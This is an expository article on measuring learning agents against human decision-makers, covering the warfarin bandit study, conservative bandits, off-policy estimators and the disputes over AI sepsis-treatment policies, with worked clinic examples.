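The drug warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too low a dose can lead to a stroke, and too high a dose can cause internal bleeding. Bastani and Bayati, in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, tested whether a bandit algorithm could learn to choose the starting dose. They describe the usual practice as starting patients on 5 mg a day and adjusting the dose over a few weeks.

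The researchers used a public dataset of patients from 21 research groups in nine countries. Doctors had found the correct dose for 5,528 of these patients by making such adjustments, and the dataset records it. The researchers could therefore hide the correct dose, show the algorithm one patient at a time, and score any choice it made.

The three dose categories were low (under 3 mg a day), medium (3 to 7 mg) and high (over 7 mg). A right choice scored 0 and a wrong one −1, so regret is the number of wrong doses. The algorithms received 93 facts about each patient, including age, weight, other medicines and genetic variants. The results are averages over ten random orderings of the patients.

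This comparison represents doctors with a rule that gives every patient a medium dose, which is right for 54% of patients. The paper's own algorithm, the LASSO Bandit, begins with simple predictions from a few of the 93 facts about each patient and uses more of them as data accumulate. The constant rule did best for about the first 200 patients, after which the LASSO Bandit overtook it. The OLS Bandit, a similar algorithm based on ordinary regression, needed more than 1,500 patients to overtake the rule. Two algorithms related to UCB, both versions of a method called OFUL, were still behind it after 5,000 patients.

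The next table shows which doses the LASSO Bandit gave, as measured after 5,000 patients.

| Correct dose | Share of patients | Given low | Given medium | Given high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Medium | 54% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| High | 13% | 3% | 90% | 7% |

When the rows are weighted by their share of patients, the LASSO Bandit chooses the right dose for about 65 patients in 100, compared with 54 for the constant rule, so its excess regret is about −11 per 100 patients. It departs from the medium dose for about 30 patients in 100. In about 20 of these cases it corrects an error, in 9 it replaces a right dose with a wrong one, and in about 1 both doses are wrong. An evaluator who treated the medium dose as correct would count all 30 as errors.

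Nearly all of the improvement goes to patients who need a low dose. Of those who need a high dose, 93% still start on too little.

Clinicians who talked with the researchers worried that the algorithm might give some patients a seriously wrong dose, meaning a low dose for someone who needs a high one, or the reverse. The algorithm does this to 0.7% of patients. The constant rule never does, because it always gives a medium dose, which is at most one step away from the right one. By the figures in the table, a seriously wrong dose would have to count roughly 16 times as much as an ordinary wrong dose before the constant rule did better than the algorithm. Bastani and Bayati suggest changing the reward to penalize larger errors more, which would also change what the algorithm learns to do.

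The researchers list several simplifications, including treating warfarin dosing as a bandit problem even though doctors eventually learn the right dose after starting with a wrong one. They chose warfarin because the right dose can be determined from the data. They note that the same evaluation would be impossible for a treatment such as chemotherapy, where no one knows how a patient would have responded to the alternatives.

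The baseline is another limitation. The study shows that an algorithm with genetic and clinical data can choose a better starting dose than a rule that ignores the patient. It doesn't compare the algorithm's doses with those individual doctors would choose from the same 93 facts. It also leaves out the weeks of adjustment in which doctors found the correct dose for all 5,528 patients.

### What later papers call the same baseline

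Several later papers use the same data and describe the baseline in different ways. Wang, Wei and Yao (2018), in *Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data*, call it "actual physicians' decisions", though they also explain that it always recommends a medium dose. Their own algorithm overtakes it after about 40 patients. Their figures for the older algorithms differ greatly from those in the original study:

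| Algorithm | Patients needed, Bastani and Bayati | Patients needed, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO Bandit | About 200 | 90 |
| OLS Bandit | More than 1,500 | 220 |
| OFUL | More than 5,000 | 180 |

The baseline is right for 54% of patients in both papers, so it can't explain the difference. The algorithms' settings are a more likely cause. A crossover point therefore describes one implementation, not how much experience algorithms in general need to match a doctor.

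*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (Li, Yang and Narisetty, 2020) replaces the original three dose categories, which were very uneven, with four that each contain about a quarter of the patients. Its "Doctor's policy" always gives the second-lowest category, which is right for 27.9% of patients. The doctors' apparent accuracy is half what it was with three categories, only because the categories changed. This policy is also not what doctors are supposed to do, since the second category covers 19.5 to 28 mg a week and the usual starting dose of 5 mg a day, or 35 mg a week, belongs in the third.

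In *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2025) write that under the doctor's policy "medium dosages were prescribed for all patients". They also fitted an ordinary linear model to the whole dataset and found that it chose the right dose for only about 67% of patients. Based on these results and the original study, the LASSO Bandit's 65% is 11 percentage points better than always prescribing a medium dose, close to the best that a linear model can do with this data, and 35 points short of always being right.

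Xiao (2019), in *Online Learning to Estimate Warfarin Dose with Contextual Linear Bandits*, more accurately calls this the "fixed-dose" baseline. Xiao lists a fixed dose as one of three common ways to choose a starting dose, along with a formula based on clinical facts and another that adds genetic information. All of Xiao's algorithms beat the fixed dose, but only some matched the clinical formula.

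The fixed dose is still a common way to start treatment, according to the review *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*. But the review also reports that the clinical formula missed the eventual dose by an average of 9.9 mg a week, compared with 13 mg for the fixed dose. This comparison was indirect, and the reviewers knew of no trial that had tested the two against each other. An evaluator who wants to know whether an algorithm would improve on good current practice should include the clinical formula as a baseline.

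### The average person and the best person

A clinic with several doctors has to decide which one to compare the agent with. Suppose three doctors would cure 50, 60 and 70 of the same 100 patients on average, and the agent would cure 63. Its excess regret is −3 against the average doctor and 7 against the best one.

When an evaluator picks the best doctor by past results, that doctor's record partly reflects luck. If 20 equally good doctors each treat 100 different patients and cure 60% on average, the one with the best record will have cured about 69. An equally good agent would cure 60 on average, and so would seem about 9 cures worse than that doctor. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of cases to choose the doctor and another set for the comparison.

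An agent that takes advice from several experts faces a similar choice of targets. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) studies an agent that divides its weight among experts and then sees how well each did. Weighting them equally forever guarantees zero regret against the average, but the agent then never benefits from knowing which expert is best. Standard algorithms move weight towards whichever expert is ahead, and can do worse than the average as a result.

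In their example, one expert succeeds in every odd round and the other in every even round, so the best, the worst and the average all succeed half the time. After the first expert succeeds, a standard algorithm gives that expert slightly more weight, but the expert fails in the next round. The second expert's success in that round makes the weights equal again, and the pattern repeats. If the algorithm shifts 1% of its weight each time, it loses 0.01 of a success in each pair of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, or 5,000 pairs, it ends up 50 successes behind each expert.

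Even-Dar and colleagues prove that for a wide class of such algorithms, regret to the best multiplied by regret to the average is at least proportional to the number of rounds, T, in the worst case. Ignoring constants, an algorithm could have a regret of 100 against both over 10,000 rounds. If its regret to the average were reduced to 10, its regret to the best would rise to at least 1,000.

The Phased Aggression algorithm gets round this limit. It starts close to the average and becomes more aggressive only as the experts' results move apart. Its regret to the average stays below a constant however long it runs, and its regret to the best exceeds the usual √T rate only by logarithmic factors. A hospital could use such a guarantee to protect itself against doing worse than its average doctor, but only if it could see how every doctor's recommendation would have turned out.

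### Staying close to a baseline while learning

Guaranteeing that an agent won't do worse than a baseline is harder with bandit feedback, because the agent has to explore. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrate the problem with a fictional company whose manager suspects that a different website would earn more. The company can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point while it tests this.

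Write μ_0 for the average reward of the default action, which is what the company or clinic does now, and α for the share it can afford to lose. The requirement for every t up to T is

Σ μ(a_s) ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ_0, summed over s = 1, …, t.

This limits the agent's excess regret over the default to α times the default's total reward.

Suppose a clinic's doctors always give B, which cures 50%, and the clinic will accept 10% fewer cures. The agent must then cure at least 45% on average. Wu and colleagues call the amount by which it exceeds this minimum its *budget*. Each patient on B adds 0.05 to the budget, while a patient on A, whose cure rate is unknown, might use up 0.45. After nine patients on B, the agent can therefore try A once, even if A never works. Once the agent is confident that A cures more than 45%, giving A also adds to the budget, and the requirement no longer restricts the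 agent.

A simple way to meet the requirement is to build up the whole budget first. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, an ordinary bandit algorithm might lose 100 cures, so the clinic would give B to the first 2,000 patients before trying anything else. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts exploring much sooner. In each round it finds the action that UCB would choose and makes a pessimistic estimate of the resulting budget. If that estimate is negative, it uses the default instead.

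This caution adds extra regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The extra regret is proportional to 1/(α × μ_0), so it doubles if the clinic halves the loss it will accept. Wu and colleagues prove that some extra regret of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

A percentage limit grows with the number of patients, so it is less restrictive than the fixed allowance in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*. In the clinic the limit is 50 cures after 1,000 patients and 500 after 10,000, so the agent can keep exploring. But the agent doesn't have to improve on the doctors to stay within the limit, and could do so by curing 46% of patients forever.

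A person's choices usually vary from case to case, so a single default action represents them poorly. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) allows the baseline to be a policy that depends on the context. The paper proves that its algorithm's regret exceeds an ordinary algorithm's by at most an amount that doesn't grow with the length of the run. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) uses a farmer's own strategy as the baseline in the same way.

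Wu and colleagues' main algorithm applies the requirement to average rewards, so an unlucky clinic could satisfy it and still cure fewer than 45% of its patients. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies it to the rewards the agent actually receives. For multi-step problems, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the agent's rewards with what the baseline would be expected to earn over the same number of steps, because a policy's early rewards can differ greatly from its long-run average.

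A limit on the running total also lets the agent concentrate the losses on a few people. After 900 patients on B, the clinic's budget is 45, which is enough to give the next 100 patients a treatment that cures nobody. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. In the clinic, this rule would prevent the agent from ever trying A, because nobody knows in advance that A cures at least 45% of patients. The rule works only if results from some actions help predict the results of others, as they do in the linear models the paper studies.

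All of these methods require knowing or learning how well the baseline performs. Wu and colleagues show that learning this along the way adds little regret. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that a company usually has plenty of data on its own strategy, but that the data may be informative only about the kinds of action the strategy takes. For example, a clinic whose doctors have always given B can know B's cure rate precisely but have no evidence about A.

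## Estimating an agent's performance from logs of human decisions

To calculate an agent's excess regret over the human, an evaluator needs the reward that people's choices earned and the reward that the agent's choices would have earned. The log records the reward from people's choices. It shows what the agent would have earned only where the agent would have made the same choice as the person, so the evaluator has to estimate the remaining outcomes from data on other patients.

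We assume for now that the log records everything that guided the doctors' choices. Otherwise, the patients who took B could differ from the rest in ways that no calculation on the log can correct for.

Take the clinic where A cures 80% of the young and 40% of the old, while B cures 50% of the young and 60% of the old. The agent has a fixed policy of giving A to the young and B to the old, which would cure 700 of 1,000 patients on average. The doctors gave most patients A. To leave luck out, suppose that every group in their log recovered at exactly its average rate:

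| Patients | Doctors' choice | Number | Cured | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | A | 450 | 360 | A |
| Young | B | 50 | 25 | A |
| Old | A | 400 | 160 | B |
| Old | B | 100 | 60 | B |

The doctors cured 605 patients, so the agent's excess regret is −95. The evaluator doesn't know the true cure rates and must estimate the agent's 700 cures from the log.

### Replay

The simplest approach is to keep only the decisions on which the agent and the doctors agree, here the 450 young patients on A and the 100 old patients on B. Of these 550 patients, 420 (76.4%) recovered. This overstates the agent's true recovery rate of 70% because young patients recover more often, and they make up 82% of the matching patients but only half of all patients.

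Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, show that matching works if the log comes from random choices. They studied Yahoo's front page, where the action is the news article that a visitor sees and the reward is 1 for a click. Their method, *replay*, goes through the log one visit at a time and asks the agent to choose an article. If the agent picks the article that the site really showed, it receives the recorded reward and learns from it. If it picks another article, the evaluator discards the visit and the agent carries on as if the visit had never happened. The estimate is the average reward over the T visits that remain:

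V̂ = (1/T) Σ r_i, summed over matching decisions.

If the site chose each of K articles with equal probability, every visit has a 1/K chance of being kept, regardless of the visitor or the agent's choice, so the kept visits are a fair sample of all visits. The researchers prove that every possible history is as likely in replay as in live use, provided that visits are independent and conditions stay the same. On Yahoo's data, replay results also agreed well with live tests of the same algorithms.

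Replay needs a lot of data, because T rounds with K possible actions take K × T logged decisions on average. Testing an agent for 10,000 rounds with 20 articles, for example, takes about 200,000 visits.

If the clinic's doctors had tossed a coin for each patient, the matches would have been 250 young patients on A and 250 old patients on B. Of these, 350 would have recovered, which gives the correct 70%. Random choices with unequal probabilities can also work if the evaluator discards some matches to restore the balance. Suppose the doctors had chosen at random with the probabilities in the table. The rarest choice is B for the young, at 10%, so the evaluator keeps each match with a probability of 0.1 divided by the probability of the choice the doctors made for that patient. This keeps one in nine of the young patients on A and half of the old patients on B, which leaves 50 of each. The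 mix is right, but the estimate uses only 100 of the 1,000 patients.

### Why a learning agent is harder to evaluate

For a fixed policy, replay becomes more accurate as the log gets longer. Li and colleagues point out that this isn't true of learning agents in general. Suppose an agent gives the first patient treatment A, then gives everyone else A if that patient recovers and B if not. If A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%, the agent cures 56% on average. But a single replay will give a rate near 60% or near 50%, even with a million patients. The evaluator has to average many replays, and each one needs fresh data to be independent of the others.

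Replay also gives the agent fewer rounds of learning than there are patients in the log. If 1,000 patients were each randomly given one of two treatments, replay produces about 500 rounds, which is too few to estimate the agent's regret after 1,000 rounds.

Most medical studies avoid these problems by training an agent on one part of the log, then freezing its policy and scoring it on the rest. This is a reasonable way to decide whether the final policy is worth using, but it measures something closer to simple regret than to cumulative regret because it leaves out the agent's losses while learning from live patients.

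### Inverse propensity weighting

Instead of throwing matches away, an evaluator can count the rare ones more heavily. Write b(a|x) for the behavior policy, meaning the probability that the doctors chose action a for a patient with context x, and π(a|x) for the agent's probability of the same choice. *Inverse propensity weighting*, which many of the medical papers call importance sampling, multiplies each recorded reward by the ratio of the two:

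V̂ = (1/n) Σ w_i r_i, where w_i = π(a_i|x_i) / b(a_i|x_i).

In the clinic, the doctors gave A to 90% of the young, so each young patient on A counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times. They gave B to 20% of the old, so each old patient on B counts five times. Patients who received a treatment the agent wouldn't have given don't count. With 360 young patients cured on A and 60 old patients cured on B, the estimate is 360/0.9 + 60/0.2 = 700 cures per 1,000 patients, which is correct.

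If a website picks articles at random, its programmers know b because they set it. Doctors don't choose at random, so the evaluator has to estimate how often they would have made each choice for a given kind of patient. Counting is enough when there are only two age groups, but dozens of measurements per patient require a statistical model, and any errors in the model carry over into the weights. If the model estimated the doctors' probability of giving B to an old patient as 10% instead of 20%, each old patient who got B would count ten times, and the estimate would be 1,000 cures in 1,000 patients.

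Unequal weights also make the log less informative than its size suggests. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

For the clinic, the effective sample size is about 327, even though the log has 1,000 patients and 550 of them match. The estimate depends heavily on the 100 old patients who got B. Suppose that, by chance, 120 old patients had received B and 72 of them had recovered. The estimate would rise from 70% to 76%, even though B worked no better.

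The *weighted* form of the estimator (also known as self-normalized) corrects much of this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V̂ = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i.

In the same unlucky log, it gives 69%. Its estimate always stays within the range of the recorded rewards, whereas the basic form can give a recovery rate above 100%. But it is biased, though the bias shrinks as the log grows. The bias is easiest to see when there is only one matching patient, because the estimate is then that patient's outcome.

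Both forms require overlap, which means that for every kind of patient, the doctors sometimes took each action the agent would take. If they had never given B to anyone old, the log would contain no evidence about half of the agent's decisions. The basic form would count the old patients as failures and give an estimate of 40%. The weighted form would leave them out and give 80%, the cure rate of the young. Neither estimate would reveal the problem, so the evaluator has to check for overlap separately.

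### Outcome models and doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to predict the outcomes that the log doesn't contain. The evaluator fits a model μ̂(a|x) of the average reward for each action and context, then averages its predictions for the agent's choices:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|x_i) μ̂(a|x_i).

This method uses the whole log and needs no choice probabilities, so its results vary less from one log to another. Its accuracy depends entirely on how well the model predicts the outcomes of the actions the agent would take, including those that doctors rarely took. Suppose the model ignores age. In the log, 61.2% of patients on A and 56.7% of patients on B recovered, so the model predicts that the agent would cure 58.9%. The doctors cured 60.5%, so the agent appears to cure 16 fewer patients per thousand than they did, when it would actually have cured 95 more.

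*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i { Σ_a π(a|x_i) μ̂(a|x_i) + w_i [r_i − μ̂(a_i|x_i)] }.

The second term measures the model's error on patients who received the treatment the agent would have chosen. In the clinic, the model that ignores age predicts 275 cures among the young patients on A, but 360 recovered, and 57 among the old patients on B, but 60 recovered. Weighted by 1.11 and 5, these errors add up to 111 cures, which brings the estimate from 589 back to 700.

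The method has this name because only one of the two ingredients has to be right. Correct probabilities compensate for a bad model, as they do here. If the model is correct, the errors in the second term average out to zero, so bad probabilities don't bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, decided against the method for their study of hospital treatment because both ingredients are difficult to estimate from complex or sparse medical records.

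### How long treatments use up the data

In multi-step problems, the agent has to agree with the doctors at every step for the final outcome to count as evidence about its policy. The weight of a patient's record is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t).

If the agent and the doctors agree with probability 0.5 at each of 10 steps, about 1 record in 1,024 matches throughout, so a log of 10,000 patients contains about ten usable records. With 20 steps, about one in a million matches. Even with 90% agreement at each step, only 35% of records match after 10 steps and 12% after 20. A learning agent can be seen as the extreme case because each of its decisions depends on all the earlier ones. Weighting a run of 1,000 patients would therefore require multiplying 1,000 ratios.

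*Per-decision* weighting multiplies the reward at each step by only the ratios up to that step, so a record still provides useful data until the first disagreement. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, but makes little difference if the only reward is whether the patient survives at the end.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, show how severe the loss can be. They studied sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every four hours, their agent chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The test data contained 3,855 intensive-care patients, but on average only 25 of them had received the treatment the agent recommended at every step. The records of these 25 were also unusually short, averaging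 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

Estimates based on so few patients were poor. Survival was worth 100 and death −100, yet the unweighted estimates fell outside this range by many orders of magnitude. The weighted estimates were realistic but too variable to distinguish the agent's performance from the doctors'. Estimates from an outcome model were far more stable and put the agent's value at about 70. But a policy that saved every patient would have scored only about 50 with stays of ordinary length, because the study discounted later rewards.

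*Smart Imitator* has a similar table for its sepsis agents, though it counts treatment decisions instead of patients:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated value | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.4% |
| POfD | 91 | 3.85 | 18.6% |
| IC-GAIL | 251 | 7.44 | 18.3% |
| ACIL | 545 | 0.83 | 17.3% |
| NFQ | 80 | 12.80 | 16.0% |
| D3QN | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.8% |
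| Smart Imitator, version 1 | 733 | 19.66 | 12.2% |
| Smart Imitator, version 2 | 860 | 20.40 | 11.9% |

The clinicians' figure is the total number of decisions in the test data, and the learned policies' figures are between 0.2% and 3.3% of that. Perera and colleagues conclude that their policies could substantially improve survival, but the last two columns are inconsistent for four of the other agents. POfD, IC-GAIL, ACIL and D3QN all have a lower estimated value than the clinicians, which is worse, but also a lower estimated mortality, which is better. The value comes from per-decision weighting, while the mortality comes from grouping patients by their predicted returns and looking up how many in each group died. At least one of these methods must be misleading for those four agents, which is a reason to doubt the favorable results that both give for Smart Imitator.

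Effective sample sizes are comparable only if researchers define them in the same way. Gottesman and colleagues count the patients whose weight isn't zero, which would give 550 for the clinic instead of 327. Evaluators should report the effective sample size and its definition beside the estimate. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, use the effective sample size to check whether a learned policy is close enough to what clinicians did for the weights to be reliable. Gottesman and colleagues suggest designing agents with effective sample size in mind, by keeping them close to current practice and letting them recommend several reasonable treatments instead of one.

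### Why regret to the optimum is harder still

All these methods estimate the reward of one policy. Calculating regret against the best action requires the reward of the best policy, which the evaluator has to find in the same noisy data. Estimating every action's average reward and taking the largest overstates the optimum, just as picking the best of 20 equally good doctors by their records overstated that doctor's skill.

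Suppose ten treatments each cure 50% of patients, and the log has 100 patients on each. Each estimated cure rate has a standard error of 0.05. The largest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the treatment with the highest estimate appears to cure about 57.7% of patients. An agent choosing among these treatments has no true regret, since they are all equally good, but its estimated regret is about 0.077 per patient, or 77 cures per thousand patients.

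The false regret grows when the evaluator looks for the best treatment separately in each subgroup of patients. With four age groups, each estimate rests on 25 patients, so the standard error doubles to 0.1 and the false regret doubles to 0.154 per patient. The evaluator can remove the upward bias by choosing the best treatment using one half of the log and estimating its cure rate using the other half. But the chosen treatment may not be the true best, so this method tends to underestimate the optimal cure rate.

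Subtracting the human's regret from the agent's avoids the problem, because the optimum cancels out. The bias returns if researchers train many agents, score them all on the same log and report the best score. With 500 equally good agents and independent errors, that score would be about three standard errors too high, so researchers would need to score the best agent again on fresh data.

### The AI Clinician

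The best-known dispute over such estimates concerns the AI Clinician, a system that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), trained it on American hospital records. The system sorted patients into 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. The outcome scored 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The researchers estimated the doctors' performance by averaging the returns that followed their actual treatments, and the system's performance by weighted importance sampling. The best policy from 500 training runs had a much higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions.

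Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of never giving either drug also beat the doctors in most of the 500 repetitions. Untreated sepsis patients are unlikely to do better, so they suspected that the evaluation was flawed. Their explanation is that some very sick patients die despite the best possible care, and these deaths count against the doctors. If the system would have treated those patients differently, their deaths have almost no weight in its score, so it can score well by disagreeing with doctors on the hardest cases.

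They also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one of these patients, it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was dangerously low. They blame the reward, which counted only survival, not blood pressure, and the original four-hour time steps, which are too long to show a sudden collapse and recovery.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy scores well because its estimate uses only patients who never received either drug, and these are the healthiest. They denied that a bias towards healthy patients also inflated their own system's score. They argued that a system that benefited from this bias would have learned to recommend no drugs, but theirs recommended more vasopressors on average than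 the doctors gave. They also restricted it to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

They objected that the new version used a different model and a small, unusual group of patients, and that a single patient's record proves nothing. They defended long-term survival as the right reward because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen survival. They agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and said they had never presented the system as ready to treat patients.

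The reply is right that Jeter and colleagues' version can't show how the original behaves, and that the no-drug result doesn't prove the system's own score was inflated. But that result confirms that the estimator can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors when the matching patients are healthier than the rest. The clinic example had the same overlap problem, where the weighted estimate was 80% because only young patients remained.

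Data on a treatment that doctors chose in 5% of cases may be enough to evaluate one decision, but the patients' records averaged about 14 steps. Even if doctors had followed the recommendation half the time at each step, only about 1 record in 16,000 would match at every step. The reply also reports that the researchers' model of patients predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy, compared with a true figure of 22.5%. This is a good test of the model where data are plentiful, but it doesn't test predictions for treatments the doctors seldom gave.

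Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, got similar results with their own agent. Never treating anyone scored highest on one of their two weighted estimates. The other, a weighted doubly robust estimate, favored the learned policy, but it relied partly on the outcome model that had proved too optimistic. The 25 patients whose treatment matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, which suggests that a shift towards milder cases isn't limited to the no-drug policy. They found that a popular graphical check was no more reliable. It plots mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the agent recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, which seems to support the agent, but policies of random doses and no treatment produced similar curves. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often,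 so almost any policy that recommends low doses will pass this check.

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) reports a small pilot study comparing the AI Clinician's doses with doctors' choices. Faisal had also helped develop the AI Clinician. Three intensive-care consultants chose doses for ten patient records and gave a range of uncertainty for each. About 23% of the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses fell outside all three consultants' ranges, compared with 3% of the doses that patients had received. For fluids, the figures were 10% for the AI Clinician and 13% for the doses received. Doses outside the consultants' ranges aren't necessarily wrong, but they need a closer look before anyone tries them.

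### Later claims of better treatment

*Position* (2024), a critical review of learned treatment policies, complains that the field has no standard way to evaluate them. The studies also differ in how they score the clinicians, which affects what a reported advantage means:

| Study | Agent's value | Clinicians' value | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komorowski and colleagues | Weighted importance sampling | Average return of actual treatments | Agent higher |
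| Perera and colleagues | Per-decision weighting | Same score, counting every logged decision | 20.40 against 9.40 |
| OVISS | Weighted importance sampling | Average reward of actual treatments | Agent ahead by 31 |
| Glucocorticoid study | Outcome model | Outcome model | 1.94 against 1.84 |

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when patients already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine should also start a second one, vasopressin. They trained a rule on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in the test data, whereas clinicians did so in 31%. The rule's estimated reward was 31 higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52).

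In a second check, the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients and found that the odds of death were 19% lower when clinicians acted as the rule recommended. This advantage was consistent across the three outside datasets, but it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward the same weight.

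The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients who eventually received it, but clinicians started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them (14%). If a rule allows only one action per hour, ordinary weighting gives the other 86% no weight when estimating the rule's final outcomes. Small changes in step length can change which patients match the rule, which may be why the result was sensitive to step length.

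The difference of 31 also can't be read as a number of lives, because the reward combined death with blood pressure, lactate (a sign of poor circulation), organ function and norepinephrine dose. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that a death subtracted 20 points while a reduction in norepinephrine added 1, so repeated small gains over a stay of up to 120 hours could outweigh a death. When OVISS scored mortality separately, the rule still performed better, but it had learned from the combined reward.

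Murray and colleagues also criticize the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison. One started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose was above 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Current evidence favors starting earlier, so they suggest a threshold of 0.25. Beating a rule that starts the drug late doesn't show that a complicated agent is necessary. They add that the estimated benefit is larger than randomized trials of vasopressin suggest. Those trials found a 5% lower risk of death, with an uncertainty range that included no effect, although they mostly tested whether to give the drug, not when. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

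The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a randomized comparison of starting vasopressin at norepinephrine-equivalent doses of 0.1 and 0.4. In OVISS, the rule's median starting point was 0.20 and the clinicians' was 0.37. The trial will test whether earlier treatment helps, but not whether the OVISS rule picks the right moment for each patient.

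*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to choose a daily dose of glucocorticoids during the first week of intensive care. These drugs reduce inflammation, and doctors disagree about when to use them in sepsis. The study evaluated the agent with fitted Q-evaluation, a multi-step outcome model that predicts the total future reward of each action in each state. The model adds the next recorded reward to its own prediction for the following state, and repeats this until the predictions settle. On patients from the database used for training, the agent scored 1.94 and the clinicians 1.84. On 372 patients from a second database, the agent scored 1.82 and the clinicians 1.71.

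Unlike the other studies, this one also used the model to score the clinicians, although their patients' outcomes were on record. Errors that affect both scores equally therefore cancel out. But comparing the clinicians' modeled score with the real outcomes also tests the model, and the model does badly on this test.

A patient who survived scored 1 and one who died scored −1. In the main database 38.6% died, so the average is about 0.23. The study also describes a version of the reward that adds points for improvements in organ function and blood sugar, up to 0.15 a day, or 1.05 over seven days. Even if every patient had earned all of those points, the clinicians' average would have been about 1.28. The model's estimate of 1.84 for the clinicians is therefore at least 0.56 too high, unless the death rate was far lower among the test patients than in the whole database. The agent's lead over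 the clinicians is only 0.10. The confidence intervals around the two scores don't overlap, but they reflect the variation between patients and leave out the model's much larger error.

The agent gave glucocorticoids less often than the clinicians did, but the study excluded patients with no record of receiving them. The data therefore offer little evidence about patients who never get these drugs. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe the policy as a source of hypotheses and call for prospective trials.

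Even a well-supported difference between an agent and clinicians may not mean that the clinicians made mistakes. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The paper doesn't conclude that the clinicians were wrong, because the data didn't show when a family had decided to stop extraordinary treatment.

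## When the person knew something the log does not record

The estimates in the previous section assumed that the log records everything that guided the doctors' choices, but it often doesn't. A doctor may choose a stronger treatment because a patient looks ill, while the log shows only the treatment. A judge may also notice things about a defendant that the case file leaves out.

Suppose half of a clinic's 1,000 patients look ill and half look well, but nobody writes this down. Treatment A is better for both groups. It cures 50% of those who look ill and 90% of those who look well, while B cures 30% and 80%. The doctors give A to 80% of the patients who look ill and to 20% of those who look well. If every group recovers at exactly its average rate, the results are:

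| Patients | Number on A | Cured on A | Number on B | Cured on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Look well | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Total, as in the log | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The log has only the bottom row, where B looks better by 12 percentage points. An evaluator would estimate that an agent that always gives B cures 700 patients, 60 more than the doctors' 640. It would actually cure 550, 90 fewer than the doctors.

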